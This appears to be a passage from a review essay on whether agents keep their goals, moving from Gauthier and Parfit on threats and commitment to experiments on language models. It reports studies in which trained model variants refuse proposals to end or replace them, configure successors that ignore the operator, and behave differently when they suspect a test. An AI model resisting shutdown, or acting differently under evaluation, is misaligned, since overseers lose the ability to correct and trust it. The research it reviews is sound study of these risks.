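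Gauthier excludes "apocalyptic" threats. Suppose a threat has only one chance in 1,000 of failing, but the agent would lose 10,000 by carrying it out. The expected loss from making the threat is 10.1, well below the 50 the agent expects to lose without it. But if the threat failed, the agent would lose far more by carrying it out than the threat could ever have saved. Gauthier's agent wouldn't carry it out, so it can't sincerely make the threat. Gauthier accepts that rational agents will sometimes miss out on the benefits of such threats.

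Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, replies to earlier versions of Gauthier's view with a story about two people on a desert island. One has a bomb and always carries out his threats, which he uses to enslave the other. The other frees himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats. Then the first man forgets this and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Parfit considers three conditions under which it might be rational to act on a disposition:

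- *It was reasonable to acquire it.* The islander should then refuse to hand over the coconut, and die.
- *It has made his life go better overall.* He should still refuse if the disposition once saved his life, even if rescuers have just landed on the beach.
- *It benefits him now.* He can hand over the coconut. But the farmer can then break his word, because being trustworthy stops benefiting him once his neighbour has helped.

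The second condition resembles Gauthier's test for policies and has the same weakness. If the last of the 20 attackers strikes, the agent keeps everything the policy has saved whether or not it retaliates. Gauthier can answer that an agent who reasoned like this could never have deterred anyone. Parfit accepts that this is a good reason to become a different kind of agent, but it doesn't give an agent with its old values a reason to retaliate.

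What the agent will do depends on how it has changed. A locked device makes it retaliate even if retaliation is irrational, while an agent with the new desire retaliates because it wants to. Gauthier's agent needs neither, because it takes its earlier commitments into account. It resembles McClennen's resolute chooser. It isn't a consequentialist in the thin sense, because the available lotteries don't determine what it will do.

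### Predictors

A predictor can give an agent reason to change how it decides, even if what it wants stays the same. In Kavka's toxin puzzle, which Gauthier discusses, a rich donor who is very good at reading intentions will pay you a million dollars if you sincerely intend at midnight to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day, but you don't have to drink it to keep the money. Kavka thinks that a rational person would see no reason to drink it in the morning, and so can't form the intention. Gauthier thinks that a rational person would form the intention and drink. He points out that it would be worth spending the night tied to a couch with a tube set to deliver the toxin at eight, if that would convince the donor, though simply deciding to drink it would be easier.

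Before Newcomb's predictor examines her, a causal decision theorist may prefer to become someone who leaves the small prize. She is then in the same position as the agent that becomes a retaliator. The contents of the closed box depend on the kind of successor she chooses. With Mary's boxes, the change raises her expected winnings from $2 to $9.

But her theory recommends only a limited change. If the predictor examined her yesterday and has already filled the box, changing herself today cannot affect its contents. She therefore has reason to become someone who leaves the small prize when the prediction is based on what she is like after the change, but who still takes both boxes when it is based on what she was like before.

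## Language models tested on whether they keep their priorities

The theorems cover agents that choose by a known formula, but nobody writes such a formula for a language model. Developers train the model to predict text, then to follow instructions and behave well, and whatever it pursues comes from that training. Researchers have begun to test whether language models meet the three premises behind Gandhi's refusal of the pill: judging a change by present values, foreseeing its effects, and expecting it to lead to less of what one values.

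### Stepping back from a task

Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, describe one way a model could stop behaving well. Suppose a model working on a long task has a stack of priorities, with "help the user without doing harm" at the top, then "speed up the website", then "rewrite the slow database query". If the query turns out not to be the problem, a competent agent steps back to the goal of speeding up the website and looks for something else to fix. Lucassen and colleagues propose that it should step back exactly when replanning from some level of the stack, with everything it now knows, would change what it does next. Stepping back sooner would only produce the same plan again, while waiting longer would waste effort on a plan it will abandon.

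The rule also applies to the model's highest priorities. If a model would abandon its good intentions after examining them, following the rule more closely will make it abandon them sooner.

Lucassen and colleagues' algorithm rebuilds each level of the plan from the levels above it. Nothing is above the first level, so the algorithm as written never replaces it. A paperclip maximiser could follow the algorithm forever and still have making paperclips as its goal. A model is at risk mainly when its top priority would fail by some further standard that it also holds.

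To test stepping back, Lucassen and colleagues had GPT-4 and its weaker predecessor GPT-3.5-turbo solve quadratic equations. The models had to start by factoring and switch to the quadratic formula only if necessary. The researchers cut each written solution every 50 characters and asked the model at each cut whether it should change its approach. A model that followed the rule perfectly would answer yes only at the point where it switched. GPT-4's rate of yes answers rose noticeably just before the switch, but GPT-3.5-turbo's didn't.

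The equations were supposed to be impossible to factor, but both of the paper's worked examples factor easily. One of them, 2x² − 32x + 78 = 0, has the roots 3 and 13, and GPT-3.5-turbo had already found both when it recommended trying something else. Giving up on factoring is a mistake in such a case, so switching is a doubtful measure of good planning. Different wordings of the question also produced quite different answers, and Lucassen and colleagues had to choose a wording arbitrarily.

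A second test of planning used a slot machine with three levers that paid 50, 100 and 150 on average. GPT-3.5-turbo did worst of the four models tested. None of the three GPT-4 versions was consistently best, and no model reliably settled on the highest-paying lever.

The test of unstable preferences used Dominion, a game in which players build a deck by acquiring cards. For each of 50 random sets of six cards, the model chose which card it preferred in each pair. If its choices formed a cycle, the researchers asked whether it would change its preferences to remove the cycle. They worded this question six ways, half of which asked about keeping the cycle instead. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo and always chose to remove them, whichever wording was used. GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes kept them.

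Lucassen and colleagues infer that more capable models are more likely to abandon an unstable commitment once they think about it, but they call their results very preliminary, and two models are little evidence of a trend with scale. The test also doesn't show whether a model would revise a final goal, because Dominion cards are only a means of winning, and a player who removes a cycle from its preferences among cards still wants to win. GPT-4 had fewer cycles, which Lucassen and colleagues say could mean either that it is approaching stable preferences that still allow people to correct it or that it is on its way to resisting correction.

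### Do a model's choices fit one ranking?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such a trend in 23 models. They had each model choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot, and fitted an average utility and a variance to every outcome. For example, if two outcomes' averages differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the model should pick the one with the higher average about 76% of the time.

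Larger models fitted this description better. Their choices among three outcomes formed a cycle less than 1% of the time, whereas tossing a coin for each pair would produce one 25% of the time. The utilities they gave to lotteries also came closer to the expected utilities. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

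These results support the first premise, that the agent judges its options by its current values, but they are weaker evidence of reflective stability. The leader's theorem excludes a consequentialist whose values fluctuate from one choice to the next, and the fitted utilities do fluctuate. The models also had to answer "A" or "B", so a model with a gap in its preferences would seem to have complete preferences if it consistently picked one side. Slightly improving one option, as with the Fabergé egg, could reveal the gap.

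Some of this consistency may come from calculating expected values. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) finds that as models have grown, their choices between gambles and sure options have become more stable and more risk neutral. It conjectures that models calculate the expected value whenever the format makes this easy. Two formats that made the calculation harder also made the models more risk averse. If the conjecture is right, the models may be less consistent when there is nothing to calculate.

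One of Mazeika and colleagues' findings is evidence against stability. They offered models a choice between $1,000 immediately and a different sum after a delay of 1 to 60 months. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, on which the discount rate falls as the delay grows, and this curve fitted larger models better than smaller ones. Strotz's proof implies that a model that discounts this way could disagree with its later self, even if its current ranking is orderly. The experiment didn't test for this disagreement directly, which would require having the model choose again between the same two dates as they came closer.

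### Asking a model to approve the change

Mazeika and colleagues also tested how models rate changes to their own preferences. They took two outcomes that a model ranked in one order, and measured how highly it rated a future in which it ranked them the other way round. Larger models had a stronger tendency to rate reversals of strong preferences below reversals of weak ones. We would expect this from the argument for goal preservation, but the measure only compares reversals with one another. A model that liked every reversal could get the same score as one that disliked every reversal, as long as both rated reversals of stronger preferences lower. Mazeika and colleagues say that their results don't show current models actively resisting changes to their values.

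Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, tested whether a model's resistance depends on what it takes itself to be. They trained variants of five open-weight models on short dialogues stating what the word "I" refers to. For one variant, "I" meant its weights, the numbers set by training, and for another it meant its goal. The researchers removed any dialogue that expressed a preference or value judgement. They then asked each variant to approve a proposal to end or replace what it identified with. In a separate scenario, someone proposed shutting the model down and giving its work to an identical or an unrelated system.

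| What "I" refers to | Change in refusals to end or replace it | Accepts identical system | Accepts unrelated system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | – | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | +45 points | 74% | 18% |
| Running process | +52 points | 11% | 5% |
| Model family | +27 points | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | +8 points | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | +24 points | 84% | 13% |

The variant that identified with its goal nearly always accepted an identical replacement, which fits Bostrom's view that preserving goals is more fundamental than survival. But the argument for goal preservation doesn't explain why the other variants resisted. In Hao and Ho's scenarios, the system would do its task equally well either way, so the variant that identified with its weights wasn't protecting them for the sake of its task.

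Hao and Ho also let the models configure a more capable successor. The original models made it follow the operator 96% of the time. The variants that identified with their goal or their preferences did so less than half the time, and trained the successor as their own continuation about as often. In another scenario, where no option mentioned the operator, the models decided whether the successor would keep their preferences. The original models preserved them 98% of the time, so their deference in the first scenario doesn't mean they were indifferent to what the successor would want.

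Every choice was hypothetical, and no model had access to its own weights. The models may also have realised that these were tests, as recent models often do. A model that suspects a test might leave its successor to the operator because it expects the examiners to approve. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's reviewers found signs that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this influence a substantive choice, in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, so one can't correct for it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns more generally that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

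### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models change their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt and could draft a new one, try it in test conversations, install it, or declare that it had finished. Each model had three runs with no assigned goal, three with the goal of making itself happier, and three with the goal of making itself better.

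Stroganov then checked a sample of the changes from the last group. The model, running on its old prompt, compared answers produced under the old and new prompts without being told which was which. Stroganov counted a verdict only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped. Gemini-3 Pro, which declared itself finished in two of its nine runs, was no longer available for this check.

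| Model | Runs finished, of 9 | New answer better | Old answer better | No clear verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The check resembles how Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent evaluates a successor. GPT-5.1 often failed it by installing prompts whose answers its earlier version ranked lower. GPT-4o rewrote its prompt 101 times in one run, and its earlier versions couldn't reliably tell the sampled answers apart.

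These models lacked foresight, the second premise. They judged each test on a single conversation, and in 631 notes on their decisions they never considered that an apparent improvement might be due to chance. A model trying to keep its standards could still lose them this way through lack of skill. Stroganov compared each version only with the one before it, so the check doesn't show whether losses build up over many rewrites, as they can for imperfect maximisers.

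The prompts' stated values changed less. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most runs of every model, usually from the first version onwards. But the models' weights stayed the same, and the five models that Stroganov could still question expressed similar values without any rewriting. The wording was less stable, and in 22 of the 54 runs a prompt lost all its vocabulary for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty at some point. One of Claude Sonnet's prompts shrank to "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." Stroganov measured the prompts' wording, not whether the models became less helpful or less safe, and three runs per condition is a small sample.

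*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 5 agents repeatedly improved a program, guided by a short statement of values. One statement favoured openness to change and another favoured caution. With fixed statements, the open agents wrote the best programs for a programming-contest problem and the cautious ones wrote the worst. When the agents could revise their statements, the differences in performance shrank to roughly a third, as the cautious agents improved and the open ones got worse. Most of the revised statements became highly specific to the task, and they tended to grow to several times their original length.

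If the agents treated their values only as subgoals, useful for getting a high score, their willingness to rewrite those values doesn't count against the argument for goal preservation. But the open agents would have scored higher with their original statement, so they didn't revise those subgoals well.

### Values that survive further training

A model's values can also last without the model deciding to keep them. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models' stances on topics such as abortion through successive stages of training. Once the models had learned to imitate example answers, three common methods of training them on people's or other models' preferences between answers barely changed their stances. The result covers two popular datasets, which may have contained little that would change those stances. Because the models could not influence their training, the study doesn't test any of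 the three premises.

Two models can also give the same answers but differ in how easily those answers can be changed. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B in different ways to reach the same political preferences, and then tried to reverse those preferences. The success of interventions that left the weights unchanged depended largely on which preference the model had acquired in its first stage of training, even if later training had replaced it.
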